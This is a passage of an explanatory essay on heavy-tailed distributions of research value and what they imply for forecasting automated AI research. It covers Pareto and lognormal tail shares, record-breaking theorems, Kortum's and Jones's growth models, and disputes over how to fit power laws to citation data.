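# Heavy-tailed scientific discovery and the forecast impact of automated research

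## What heavy tails are and why they matter for automated research

A few papers, patents and experiments account for much of what a scientific field achieves, and the many others account for little. Statisticians call this pattern a heavy-tailed distribution. It has long interested people who fund science or hire scientists. It now also matters to people who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence, because AI systems have begun to do automated research, which means generating, testing and selecting research ideas with little human labour per idea.

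Suppose AI lets a field try ten times as many ideas as it tries today. How much does the value of its research rise?

Ten times as many ideas would produce ten times as much value if the new ideas were as good on average as the old ones and their values added up. Either condition may fail. A field often adopts the best method it has found and drops the rest, in which case only the best idea counts. The best of a larger pool may be much better or hardly better at all, depending on the shape of the distribution. AI systems might also produce ten times as many ordinary ideas but no more of the rare excellent ones. How much that shortfall matters depends on how much of the total value came from the excellent ideas.

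### Draws and tails

Models of research usually treat each idea tried as a *draw*, meaning that its value X is a random sample from a distribution F of idea quality (X ~ F). This leaves out a lot, including that researchers learn from their failures and that two near-copies of one idea are not really two separate draws.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are common enough to make up a large share of the total, and thin-tailed if they become rare so fast that they add little to it. Mathematicians use the exponential distribution as the dividing line. Its chance of exceeding x, written P(X > x), is e^(−sx) for some fixed rate s. *Modeling biological networks* (2021) defines a heavy tail as one that shrinks more slowly than every exponential, which means that e^(sx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive s. By this definition, the power law and the lognormal are heavy-tailed,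 but the normal and the exponential are not.

*How much does performance differ between people?* (Daniel and Todd, 2021), a review of evidence on unequal achievement, gives a more everyday example, in which people enter a room one at a time. Each new tallest person is usually about a centimetre taller than the previous one, and the margin shrinks as the room fills. For wealth, the margin between successive records grows, and the first billionaire to enter may own more than everyone else in the room combined.

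In a *power law*, or Pareto distribution, P(X > x) = (m/x)^alpha for x above a minimum m. A lower *tail exponent*, alpha, means a heavier tail. When alpha is 2, doubling x cuts the chance of exceeding it to a quarter, and an idea that beats a previous record of 100 units will be worth 200 units on average.

A low alpha undermines familiar statistics. As the textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) sets out, a Pareto tail has no finite variance when alpha is 2 or less and no finite mean when it is 1 or less. An infinite mean does not require an idea of infinite value. The physicist Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, explains that every actual sample has a finite average, but the average swings so widely from one sample to the next that it is a poor guide to the following one. A forecaster who multiplies "the average value of an idea" by the number of ideas is therefore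 assuming an alpha above 1. (Published exponents need care, since two conventions are in use. Newman's alpha describes the density of the distribution and is larger by one: his 2.09 for the net worth of the richest Americans is 1.09 on the scale above.)

The *lognormal* is the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normal: X = e^(μ + σZ), where Z is a standard normal variable and σ, or sigma, sets how unequal the values are. It tends to appear when many independent factors multiply, so that modest differences in each can compound into large ones. Daniel and Todd recount Shockley's speculative 1957 suggestion that publishing papers depends on the product of about eight abilities, from thinking of a good problem to persisting with revisions. A scientist 50% better than a colleague at each of the eight would then be about 26 times as productive.

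### How much the top holds

For a Pareto distribution, one short formula gives the share of the total that the top fraction p holds:

S(p) = p^(1 − 1/alpha)

Under a power law, the top fraction p begins at the value m · p^(−1/alpha). The average value above any threshold is that threshold times alpha/(alpha − 1), so the top group's average is p^(−1/alpha) times the overall average. Multiplying by the group's size, p, gives the formula for its share of the total, p^(1 − 1/alpha). The formula requires an alpha above 1, because otherwise the total is not finite. *Capital and Labor Income Pareto Exponents in the United States, 1916-2019* (2022) states that the relation also holds, up to a constant factor, when only the upper tail is Pareto and p is small.

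At alpha 1.5, the top 1% of ideas hold 0.01^(1/3) of the value, or about 22%. The table compares this with other cases. The half-normal in the last row is the right half of a normal curve centred on zero.

| Distribution | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, alpha 1.5 | 22% | 10% | 4.6% |
| Pareto, alpha 2 | 10% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Pareto, alpha 3 | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.22% |
| Lognormal, sigma 1 | 9.2% | 1.8% | 0.33% |
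| Lognormal, sigma 0.5 | 3.4% | 0.48% | 0.06% |
| Exponential | 5.6% | 0.79% | 0.10% |
| Half-normal | 3.6% | 0.45% | 0.05% |

The top 1% of ideas holds nearly the same share of total value under a lognormal with sigma 1 as under a Pareto with alpha 2. The top 0.01% holds three times as large a share under the Pareto, and the gap keeps widening further out. This makes forecasting difficult, because a field that has tried a thousand ideas has seen roughly its one-in-a-thousand idea. Ten times as many draws would take it to the one-in-ten-thousand idea, where the two distributions differ and the field has little data.

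Whether a distribution is heavy-tailed also doesn't determine how large a share its top holds. The exponential is thin-tailed, but its top 1% holds more than the top 1% of a Pareto with alpha 3, and the order reverses only further out. A lognormal with sigma 0.5 is mathematically heavy-tailed, but it is close to half of a bell curve at every level in the table. Daniel and Todd therefore advise against treating heavy-tailedness as a yes-or-no property. The share held by the top 1% or 0.1% is a more useful measure.

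Even that answer can be unreliable. In a case they describe, two standard software packages fitted a power law to the same data on how long authors stay on the *New York Times* bestseller list. Their estimates of alpha, 1.08 and 1.20, look close, but they imply shares of 71% and 46% for the top 1% of authors.

The formula quantifies the worry about ordinary ideas. Suppose a field produces ten times as many ideas in the lower 99% but no more in the top 1%. If the values of ideas add up, total value rises 9.6-fold at alpha 3, 9.1-fold at alpha 2 and 8.1-fold at alpha 1.5. The increase is much smaller only when the tail is very heavy. At alpha 1.1, the top 1% of ideas holds 66% of the value, and total value rises 4.1-fold. How the values combine can matter as much as the exponent. If only the single best idea counts, and the field already had ideas from its top 1%, the extra ordinary ideas add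 no value at any alpha.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Evidence about tails comes from records of different things, so applying an exponent estimated for one to another requires justification.

Each draw represents the quality of an idea, which nobody observes directly. Whether idea quality is heavy-tailed also depends on the scale used to measure it. Taking the logarithm of a lognormal quantity turns a heavy tail into a thin one without changing the order of the ideas. A bounded scale rules out large outliers. Daniel and Todd point out that the best films could not hold a large share of all rating points on a site that rates films from 1 to 10, and the same is true of a test scored from 0 to 100. A claim that idea quality is heavy-tailed therefore needs a unit, such as money or computing time saved.

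Much of the evidence concerns citations because they are easy to count. Citations can exaggerate differences in quality because papers that are already cited attract more citations, a process called cumulative advantage. Citation databases also leave out ideas that were never published, which understates the differences among all ideas tried. Suppose one idea in ten becomes a paper, the other nine are worthless, and the value of papers follows a power law with alpha 2. The top 1% of papers then hold 10% of the value, but the top 1% of all ideas tried, which are the top 10% of papers, hold 32%.

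A person's output adds up many ideas, so it combines how many papers they write with how good those papers are, and some of the luck averages out. The same data can therefore show different degrees of concentration, depending on what is measured. Daniel and Todd calculate that, in the model Sinatra and colleagues fitted to long careers in physics, the top 1% on each measure accounts for 8.7% of the luck attached to single papers, 7.2% of career citations, 4.0% of papers written and 3.1% of underlying ability. Using the 8.7% figure to measure how much scientists differ in talent would greatly overstate the differences.

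Gains in money or performance are closest to what most forecasts try to predict, but money reflects markets as well as ideas. When a product costs almost nothing to copy, a slightly better one can take most of the sales. Among companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 1% account for more than four-fifths of the total market value, but that share reflects both the quality of their ideas and the structure of the markets they entered. A performance gain, such as a cheaper way to train a model, is less affected by markets, although its value still depends on how widely people use it.

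### Inequality that someone could have predicted

A heavy tail in the value of past ideas does not show that anyone could have picked out the best ones beforehand. Let Y be an idea's eventual value and X everything a judge knew before trying it. The spread of Y is the inequality we see afterwards, and the spread of E[Y | X], the judge's best estimate for each idea, is the part that was predictable.

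The distribution of outcomes can differ completely from the distribution of predicted outcomes. Lottery winnings are heavy-tailed, but if we know in advance only how many tickets each person holds, predicted winnings are exactly as unequal as ticket holdings. Daniel and Todd give another example, in which performance is intelligence times luck. Intelligence is normally distributed and measurable, while luck is lognormal, unmeasurable and independent of intelligence. Intelligent people do better on average and outcomes are heavy-tailed, but predicted performance is intelligence times a constant, so it is thin-tailed. A trait can therefore correlate with success without explaining the heavy tail. Daniel and Todd guess that predictable performance is often heavy-tailed in complex work such as science, though they call this debatable.

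*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point with two imaginary worlds. Stable qualities explain nearly all the variance in success in a "skill world" and almost none in a "luck world". Both worlds can produce the same heavy-tailed distribution of outcomes, so an observer cannot tell from the distribution alone which one is real. The researchers then tried to predict how far posts would spread on Twitter. Even with very rich data, including how identical content had done before, their best models explained less than half of the variance. That figure should not be applied to scientific ideas, but it is a reason not to assume that better data would make success fully predictable.

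Even partial foresight can help a lot. Suppose idea values are lognormal with sigma 1, and a judge's estimates capture half of the variance in the logarithm of value. The ideas this judge ranks in the top 1% hold 5.3% of the total value, compared with 9.2% for the true top 1% and 1% for a random selection. If the judge captures only a quarter of the variance, the figure is 3.4%. Research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments to pursue, is the ability to make predictions that correlate with the truth. Good taste lets a laboratory skip most of the weak ideas. If nobody has it, the laboratory has to test ideas by experiment, and the number of experiments it can run determines how fast it makes progress.

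At least at OpenAI, automated research in late 2026 has gone further in carrying out experiments than in supplying the central ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the company cautioned that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate. The researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, September's flagship model, credited people with every idea they named as central. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some described working ideas out in conversation with the company's coding agent. This evidence comes from one company's measurements and its employees' recollections.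 The number of draws, meaning experiments, does seem to be rising. An earlier OpenAI report, of September 6, put experiments per active experimenter in August at their highest since the company began tracking them in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power also grew a great deal over that time, so the agents' part in the increase is uncertain.

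## What more ideas buy in theory

The value of running more experiments depends on how often a new idea beats the best existing one, and by how much. In the simplest search model of discovery, a field draws ideas one at a time from a fixed distribution, tests each one to learn its value, and uses the best found so far. New best ideas then appear equally often whatever the distribution's shape, but its tail determines how much each improves on the previous best.

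### How often a new idea sets a record

Suppose a field has tested K ideas and now tests one more. If the ideas' values are independent draws from the same distribution and no two tie, each of the K + 1 ideas is equally likely to be the best, so the newest has a 1/(K + 1) chance of setting a record. The second idea sets a record half the time, and the tenth does so a tenth of the time.

Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records in K draws, which is close to ln K + 0.58. A field can expect about 7.5 records in its first 1,000 draws and only 2.3 more in the next 9,000. There is a one-in-ten chance that those 9,000 bring no records, because the best of 10,000 independent draws is equally likely to be any of them.

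These are averages over all the ways the search might have gone. A field also knows how good its best idea is, and an unusually good one is harder to beat. The economist Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proved a theorem that covers this case. Let T(x) be the chance that a draw exceeds x, and let Z be the best of K draws. T(Z) is then the chance that the next draw beats the record. As K grows, the product K · T(Z) settles down to an exponential random variable with a mean of 1, for any continuous distribution in which T falls steadily as x rises. The proof is short:

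1. The best of K draws is no higher than x only if all K draws are no higher than x. Since the draws are independent, P(Z ≤ x) = (1 − T(x))^K.
2. Pick a number t between 0 and K, and let x be the value that a draw exceeds with a chance of t/K. Because T falls as x rises, K · T(Z) is at least t exactly when Z is no higher than x.
3. Putting T(x) = t/K into the first step gives P(K · T(Z) ≥ t) = (1 − t/K)^K.
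4. As K grows, (1 − t/K)^K approaches e^(−t), which is the chance that an exponential variable with a mean of 1 exceeds t.

The shape of the distribution no longer matters at the third step because whether an idea sets a record depends only on its rank. Under any distribution, one idea in a thousand is in the top thousandth. The best of K ideas therefore tends to lie in roughly the top 1/K of the distribution, whether the values there are enormous or only slightly above average.

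So after 1,000 draws, the next idea has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating the record. The true chance depends on how lucky the field has been so far, and the exponential variable describes this variation. Nine times out of ten, the true chance lies between 1 in 19,500, if the field has already had a very lucky find, and 1 in 330, if it has been unlucky.

The theorem also holds when idea quality has a ceiling. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of 1,000 draws is around 99.9. New records keep arriving at the usual rate, but together they can add only about 0.1.

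### How much better the best idea becomes

The size of the improvement comes from setting K · T(Z) equal to the exponential variable, ε, and solving for Z. For a Pareto distribution with minimum m, T(x) = (m/x)^alpha, so

Z = m · K^(1/alpha) · ε^(−1/alpha)

Apart from luck, the best idea grows as K^(1/alpha). At alpha 2, it grows with the square root of the number of draws.

For an exponential distribution, T(x) = e^(−sx), and the same step gives Z = (ln K − ln ε)/s, so the value of the best idea grows only with the logarithm of K. For a normal distribution, the best idea is roughly √(2 ln K) standard deviations above the mean, which grows even more slowly. A lognormal variable is e raised to a normal variable, so the value of its best idea grows roughly as e^(σ√(2 ln K)).

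The table shows what happens to a field that has already drawn 1,000 ideas. Its figure for the best of K draws is the value that one draw in K exceeds on average, which leaves out the effect of luck.

| Distribution of idea value | Rise in the best with 10,000 draws | Rise in the best with 1 million draws | Total draws needed to double the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, alpha 1.5 | 4.6 times | 100 times | 2,800 |
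| Pareto, alpha 2 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 4,000 |
| Pareto, alpha 3 | 2.2 times | 10 times | 8,000 |
| Lognormal, sigma 1 | 1.9 times | 5.3 times | 13,000 |
| Lognormal, sigma 0.5 | 1.4 times | 2.3 times | 260,000 |
| Exponential | 1.33 times | 2 times | 1 million |
| Normal, centred on zero | 1.20 times | 1.5 times | 3 billion |

The lognormal with sigma 1 and the Pareto with alpha 2 hold similar shares in their top 1%, but their best draws keep diverging as the number of draws grows. Each further tenfold increase in draws again multiplies the best Pareto draw by 3.2, but multiplies the best lognormal draw by 1.7 and then 1.6.

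The results in the rows for thin-tailed distributions depend on where zero is on the value scale. If the average idea's value is ten standard deviations above zero, the best of 10,000 normal draws is only about 5% better than the best of 1,000.

The table holds the number of draws fixed, but AI might instead make each test cheaper and let the laboratory choose how many to run. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham's 2025 draft on AI and innovation, describes the natural stopping rule, which is to keep drawing until the expected improvement from one more test equals its cost. Under a Pareto tail, the next draw has about a 1/K chance of beating the record, and it does so by an average margin of Z/(alpha − 1). At alpha 2, the expected improvement therefore falls only with the square root of K. If the cost of a test drops to a tenth, 100 times as many tests are worth running, and the best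 idea becomes ten times as good. At alpha 3, 32 times as many are worth running, for a 3.2-fold gain. Under an exponential tail, the average margin never grows, so only ten times as many are worth running, and the gain is the 1.33-fold one in the table. With a heavy tail, cheaper testing thus makes more additional tests worth running, and a given increase in testing improves the best idea more. The laboratory has to be able to fund those tests, however, and at alpha 2 its total spending on them rises tenfold.

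### Steady growth from a Pareto tail

Economists developed these models to explain growth over decades. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) tried to explain why patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant over forty years while American research employment rose sixfold.

*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), his earlier working paper, sets out the model in detail. The economy makes a fixed range of products. Researchers have ideas at a steady rate, and each idea applies to a randomly chosen product and has a randomly drawn quality. An inventor can patent an idea only if it beats every earlier idea for that product. Since the chance of a record falls as 1/K whatever the distribution of idea quality, the number of patents per year is proportional to current research divided by all past research. If research grows by 5%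 a year, the stock of past research eventually grows by 5% a year too, so the number of patents per year becomes constant.

Steady growth in productivity requires the values of ideas to follow a Pareto distribution. If the number of records per year is constant, each record must on average improve on the last by the same percentage. Let T(x) be the chance that an idea's value exceeds x. If the old record is x, the chance that a record-breaking idea beats it by a factor of at least y is T(xy)/T(x). For the percentage steps to stay the same, this ratio must not change as x rises. If we measure values in units of the lowest possible value, this means that T(xy) = T(x) · T(y). Only power functions satisfy this equation, so the distribution must be Pareto. Productivity then grows at the growth rate of the research stock divided by alpha, the Pareto exponent.

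Because K counts all past draws, a faster pace of research takes time to show its full effect. Suppose that research has been growing by 5% a year and that alpha is 2, so that the best idea improves by 2.5% a year. The stock of past research then equals 20 years of work at the current pace. If AI suddenly raises the pace tenfold and the pace then stays constant, the stock grows by 50% in the first year and the best idea improves by 22%. After 18 years, the stock is ten times its original size, the best idea is 3.2 times as good, and annual improvement has fallen back to 2.5%. A one-time jump in the pace of research therefore speeds up improvement only temporarily, and sustaining the faster improvement requires the pace to keep rising.

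Kortum's equation also gives a rough way to measure alpha, because a 1% rise in the research stock should come with a productivity rise of 1/alpha percent. Kortum reported that statistical estimates of this productivity rise were generally below 0.1%, which would put alpha above 10. With an alpha of 10, ten times as many draws would make the best idea only 1.26 times as good. But he also found that estimates this low would mean industrial research accounted for just 10% to 20% of observed productivity growth. Either industrial research explains little of growth, or the estimates greatly understate its effect. The estimates are also for productivity across whole industries, which may behave very differently from the value of single ideas.

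### Thin tails and many combinations

Jones doubted that growth should require such a particular distribution. He noted that Pareto distributions elsewhere in economics emerge from a growth process, which makes it awkward to assume one in order to get growth. He also wanted to revive the older view that new ideas are mostly combinations of existing ones.

In his model, an idea is a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of N ingredients. There are K = 2^N possible recipes, or about a thousand for 10 ingredients, a million for 20 and a billion for 30. The field tests every recipe and uses the best. With an exponential tail, the value of the best idea grows in proportion to ln K, which equals N · ln 2, so if N rises by 2% a year, that value does too. With a normal distribution, it grows in proportion to √N, or by about 1% a year. Steady growth no longer needs a Pareto tail, because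 the number of recipes rises fast enough to make up for a thin tail.

In the full model, N rises because the number of researchers does. For a tail that falls as e^(−x^β), Jones derives the long-run growth rate as

g = λ · n / (β · (1 − φ))

where n is the growth rate of the population and hence of the number of researchers. The parameter λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and φ is above zero if past discoveries make new ingredients easier to evaluate. A higher β means a thinner tail and slower growth.

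With lognormal draws, the best idea grows faster than this. The logarithm of a lognormal draw is normal, so with combinatorial growth the *logarithm* of the best idea grows with √N, and hence at a steady percentage rate. The best idea itself therefore grows at an ever-increasing rate. If sigma is 1 and the number of ingredients rises by 2% a year, the best idea improves by about 12% a year when N is 100 and by about 24% a year when N reaches 400, some 70 years later. Steady growth with lognormal draws requires the number of recipes to rise faster than exponentially but more slowly than 2^N. With Pareto draws, growth would accelerate even faster than with lognormal ones.

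A long record of steady growth is therefore weak evidence about the tail. It fits a Pareto tail with an exponentially growing number of draws, an exponential tail with a combinatorially growing number, and a lognormal with something in between. It even fits a constant number of draws per year if the logarithm of value has a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1, though Jones treats that case as an illustration, not a realistic model. The number of improvements can help distinguish thin tails from Pareto tails. Steady growth requires only a constant flow of new records under a Pareto tail, because each is a large improvement, but a rising number under a thin tail, where each is small. Jones tests this prediction against counts of patents and publications.

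The models also disagree about automated research, and how they disagree depends on what AI multiplies. In a field with 100 ingredients and an exponential tail, ten times as many *recipes* is equivalent to 3.3 more ingredients and improves the best idea by about 3%. Ten times as many *ingredients*, with every combination tested, makes the best idea ten times as good, which is more than Kortum's model gives at alpha 2 for ten times as many draws. A forecaster who puts "ten times as much research" into one of these models has to decide whether an AI system that runs ten times as many experiments is testing ten times as many recipes or somehow testing all the combinations of ten times as many ingredients. The first is much closer to what running an experiment usually means.

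### When every good idea counts

The calculations so far assume that a field uses only its best idea. That assumption suits competing ways of doing one job, such as alternative engine designs, but not treatments for different diseases, where a second useful discovery adds to the first.

If the total value of research is the sum of the values of individual ideas, ten times as many draws from any distribution with a finite mean produce ten times the expected total. In this case, a heavy tail doesn't change the expected return from more research, but it makes that return much less predictable.

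If idea values are lognormal with sigma 1, the total value of 1,000 ideas typically varies by about 4% from one set to another, and the total value of 10,000 ideas by about 1.3%. With a Pareto tail at alpha 1.5, the variance is infinite and the average settles more slowly. Ten times as many ideas reduce the typical percentage variation to 46% of its earlier size, compared with 32% when the variance is finite. A field with this Pareto tail produces less than its long-run average most of the time, and an occasional enormous success makes up the difference.

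The tail also determines how long a field waits for a big success. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas a year and wants one worth 50 times the average. Under a Pareto tail with alpha 2, one idea in 10,000 is that good, so the laboratory waits ten years on average. Under a lognormal with sigma 1, it waits almost 200 years. Under an exponential, it would need to test about 5 × 10^21 ideas. Testing ten times as many ideas a year cuts each wait to a tenth, so the average falls to one year under the Pareto and about 20 years under the lognormal, but is still about 5 × 10^17 years under the exponential.

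Most real fields lie in between, with many separate problems and one best solution to each. Kortum's economy has this form, since each product uses its own best technique. If ten times as many ideas go to the same set of problems, value rises by a factor of 10^(1/alpha), just as it would for a single problem. If they instead go to ten times as many equally valuable problems, value rises tenfold.

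Improvements can also multiply. Ten compatible techniques that each cut the cost of a process by 5% make it 1.7 times as efficient, and a hundred would make it nearly 170 times as efficient. Many small, ordinary ideas can therefore produce a very large gain, as long as they are compatible and there are that many to find.

### When ideas resemble one another

The assumption that most simplifies these models is that draws are independent, and it is hard to believe. Cunningham points out that if draws were independent and came from one fixed distribution, a caveman would have been as likely as a software engineer to invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Jones partly answers this objection by treating new ideas as ingredients for later ones, so that a smartphone can't be invented before the telephone and the semiconductor, even though the set of all possible recipes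 never changes. This explains the order of discoveries but not how inventors choose what to try. Cunningham observes that most real searches seem to have some direction, as when Edison tested filaments.

Cunningham pictures possible ideas as places in a landscape, where the height of each place is unknown until someone visits it. He distinguishes three kinds of landscape by how much visiting one place reveals about others.

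In a *random* landscape, the height of each place is independent of the others. A searcher needs to remember only the best place found and which places they have already tried. Intelligence doesn't help them choose where to try next, so the number of tests limits progress. Cunningham gives the discovery of new viruses and species as examples.

In a *rugged* landscape, nearby places have similar heights but distant ones are unrelated, as along the path of a random walk. The best guess about an untested place depends only on its nearest tested neighbours. Searchers can do better than chance, but the calculation is simple, so Cunningham concludes that a lack of intelligence doesn't limit them here either.

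In a *regular* landscape, an underlying pattern connects distant places, so every past result, including every failure, helps predict the next one. A searcher who is better at finding the pattern needs fewer tests. Cunningham expects AI to have its largest effect here, and he includes protein folding and the search for candidate drugs in this group. These classifications are his judgements, and many fields probably contain all three kinds of problem.

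Structure can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to find the best design. Twenty switches, each on or off, give about a million possible designs. If each switch adds or subtracts a fixed amount of value regardless of the others, 21 tests are enough to find the best design, one with every switch off and one with each switch turned on alone. If the million values are instead shuffled among the designs at random, their distribution stays the same, including its tail, but the 21 tests give no information about the other designs, and finding the best one for certain means testing all of them.

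The tail of the distribution is therefore not enough to predict what more research will achieve. The sum of 20 similar effects has a roughly normal distribution, for which the table shows very low returns to extra draws, yet a searcher who understands the structure can find the best design almost directly. The record alone is also a poor summary of what researchers in a field like this know. Two laboratories may have equally good best designs, but the one that has worked out what each switch does will soon make much faster progress.

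Extra draws can also be worth less when ideas resemble each other. If an AI system proposes ideas in clusters of ten near-copies, its 10,000 ideas amount to about 1,000 independent ones, and the best of them is hardly better than the best of 1,000. Jones leaves correlated draws for future work, but he notes that when correlation fades quickly, statisticians can treat blocks of similar draws as single independent ones. His results would then probably still hold with a smaller effective K. That reasoning applies to locally similar ideas, but not to a searcher who learns the layout of the whole landscape.

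Better prediction may also change which questions researchers pursue. In a theoretical model, Gans finds conditions under which discoveries fall exactly at the limit of the AI's capability, so that knowledge expands in uniform steps. AI changes how researchers in the model trade novelty against reliability, without making them uniformly more or less ambitious.

### The limit on testing

A field can benefit from 2^N recipes only if it can find out which of them are good. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) argues that this ability is the ultimate limit to growth. It models research on an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to make new ones, which can then be crossed themselves. The number of possible crosses soon becomes enormous, and progress then depends on the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones.

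*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on long-run innovation, describes the change from one regime to the other. At first there are few combinations, a society has the resources to investigate them all, and progress accelerates as each discovery adds to the supply. Later there are more combinations than research and development can cover, and growth depends on how fast the resources for it expand. On this account, mature fields already have more ideas than they can investigate, and AI that only proposes ideas would add to the excess.

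Jones takes seriously the objection that his model needs researchers to evaluate a number of recipes that doubles with every new ingredient. His main reply is that perhaps only good ideas take time to evaluate. He recounts that when Paul Romer lectured on the vast number of possible combinations, the economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of them weren't like chicken ice cream. A cook can reject that recipe without making it. Chess grandmasters likewise find strong moves without examining most of the possible lines, whose number also grows explosively.

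The reply is plausible as a description of how people work, but it seems to conflict with the model's assumption that the values of recipes are independent. A cook can dismiss chicken ice cream because experience with other dishes suggests how it would taste, and a grandmaster's judgement likewise comes from thousands of other positions. If the values of recipes were independent, past results would not help predict new ones, and researchers would need some other signal of quality to reject bad recipes quickly enough to make combinatorial search feasible.

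Where such structure exists, AI can help choose what to test. Cunningham disagrees with the view, which he attributes to the AI researchers Jeff Dean and Demis Hassabis, that AI will be useful only where evaluation is cheap. Computers can make tests cheaper, but they can also help identify which alternatives are worth testing, which is valuable even when each test is as expensive as a drug trial or a large training run. Agrawal and McHale describe conditions under which replacing theory and intuition with more accurate AI predictions makes successful innovation more likely and searches shorter, though they add that the gains may not appear without significant investment in testing capacity.

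The size of that constraint depends on how well the laboratory can predict the value of ideas. Suppose AI gives a laboratory ten times as many ideas of the same average quality, but it can test only as many as before, and its output is the sum of the values of the ideas it tests. If it can't tell the ideas apart, its output doesn't change. If values are lognormal with sigma 1 and its predictions capture half of the variance in log value, testing the most promising tenth raises output to 2.8 times its previous level. Perfect predictions would raise it to 3.9 times that level, while testing ten times as many ideas would raise it tenfold without any predictions.

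## How unequal papers are, from citation records

Citation counts are the largest body of data for estimating how unequal scientific contributions are. Golosovsky and Solomon recount in *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions* (2012) that the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in 1965 that citation counts have a heavy tail, which a power law roughly describes. Researchers still disagree about whether the tail is a power law and how much of it reflects differences between the papers themselves.

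### The papers of 1981

*How Popular is Your Paper?* (Redner, 1998) counted the citations that 783,339 papers published in 1981 had received by June 1997. The papers came from all the journals in a large commercial index. About 47% had no citations, 81% had ten or fewer, and only 64 papers had more than 1,000. The most cited had about 8,900. The 2,103 papers with more than 200 citations, about one in 370, received at least 8% of all the citations.

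Redner then ranked the papers by citations. Among the top 12,000, a paper's citation count fell roughly as its rank to the power of −0.48, so the number of papers with more than x citations falls as x^(−1/0.48), which makes alpha about 2.1. (Redner reports 3.08 because he uses the exponent of the density, which is one higher. The exponents below all use the lower convention.) Fitting the counts directly gave him an alpha of 1.6 to 1.8. He considered the data on the most cited papers too sparse to settle the exponent.

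His ranking implies that the top 1% of papers received about 23% of all citations. If citations followed a Pareto distribution throughout, with an alpha of 2.1, that share would be only 9%. The power law covers just the top 1.5% of papers, and the rest, nearly half of them uncited, received far fewer citations than a Pareto distribution would give them. A forecaster therefore can't work out how concentrated citations are from the tail exponent alone.

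### Why a straight line proves little

On a plot with two logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with a slope of −alpha. Researchers have often plotted their data this way and concluded from a fairly straight line that it followed a power law. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) shows why this is unreliable. Samples of 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal with sigma 2 and an exponential all looked roughly straight when plotted this way.

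A lognormal density curve bends only gradually on a log-log plot. Its slope steepens by ln 10/σ² with every tenfold rise in x, which is 0.58 when σ is 2. In a small sample, the few points at the top scatter too widely to show such a slight bend.

Fitting the line by ordinary regression can also give the wrong exponent. When Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values from a power law with an alpha of 1.5, regression on the histogram gave an alpha of 0.5 or lower. A high R², the usual measure of how closely a line fits, doesn't show that the data follow a power law, because a straight line can also closely fit data from other distributions. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) fits power laws to citations in several branches of AI research and still treats an R² of about 0.8 as a good fit. *StatCite* (2026), a data set of citations among statistics papers,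 interprets a nearly straight line more cautiously, as suggesting only that the tail is heavy.

Clauset and colleagues proposed a test with three steps:

1. For each possible starting point of the tail, x_min, fit a power law to the n values above it, using alpha = n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min), with a small adjustment for whole-number counts. Keep the starting point at which the fitted curve lies closest to the data, judged by the largest gap between their cumulative curves.
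2. Simulate thousands of data sets that follow the fitted power law above x_min and resemble the real data below it, and fit each one in the same way. The p-value is the share of simulated sets that have a larger gap than the real data. If it is 0.1 or less, reject the power law.
3. Compare the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal by calculating which makes the observed values more probable, and check whether the difference could be due to chance.

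They applied the test to Redner's 1981 papers, and the power law passed with a p-value of 0.20 and an alpha of 2.16 for a tail starting at about 160 citations. That tail contains only 3,455 papers, fewer than 1% of those with any citations. The test ruled out an exponential, but a lognormal fitted the tail as well as the power law did. Ambiguous results like this were common. Of 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws, 17 passed the second step, but only the word counts in *Moby Dick* gave convincing support for a power law over the alternatives.

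### Where the tail begins

The result depends heavily on x_min, the point where the fit starts. If x_min is too low, the many ordinary papers distort the exponent, and if it is too high, so few papers remain that the test can hardly reject anything. Earlier analyses of Redner's data put alpha at 1.9 and 1.5, and neither agrees with 2.16. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) describes the same problem beyond this dataset. Newman's earlier review and the paper by Clauset and colleagues cover 11 of the same phenomena but report different exponents, partly because they use different fitting ranges.

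In some literatures, the power law seems to begin at very low citation counts. *Scale-free identity* (2024), a study of research on social networks, finds that a power law with an alpha of 1.67 is plausible for citations in the field's web-science branch from about 4 citations upward.

Supporters of the power law and supporters of the lognormal are often describing different parts of the distribution. A power law that starts at 160 citations describes only the most cited 1% of papers, while the other 99% largely determine any lognormal fitted to the whole set. *Impact of individual actions on the collective response of social systems* (2026) reports that in a scientific citation network, a lognormal fitted the counts from 1 upward very well, and a power law fitted well only in the tail. Redner's own results also changed with the data. When he later studied 110 years of papers in the *Physical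 Review* journals, a lognormal fitted better than a power law, according to *How a "Hit" is Born* (2007).

Golosovsky and Solomon tried to settle the question with a large and fairly uniform set of papers. They counted citations up to July 2008 for 418,438 physics papers published in 82 journals from 1980 to 1989. A lognormal fitted the papers with fewer than 400 citations, which were 99.7% of the total, but it underestimated how many papers had more. A power law with an alpha of 2.15, modified to bend at low counts, fitted the data up to about 1,000 citations. The 190 papers above that, which Golosovsky and Solomon called "runaways", had even more citations than the power law implied.

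In their experience, either curve fits a set of about 1,000 papers, the power law fits better in a set of about 10,000, and the runaways appear only in larger sets. They compared the fitted curves with the data but did not run the simulations that Clauset and colleagues recommend. Even so, a lognormal that predicts far too few of the most cited papers is a serious problem for anyone extrapolating to rarer successes.

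### Dividing by the field average

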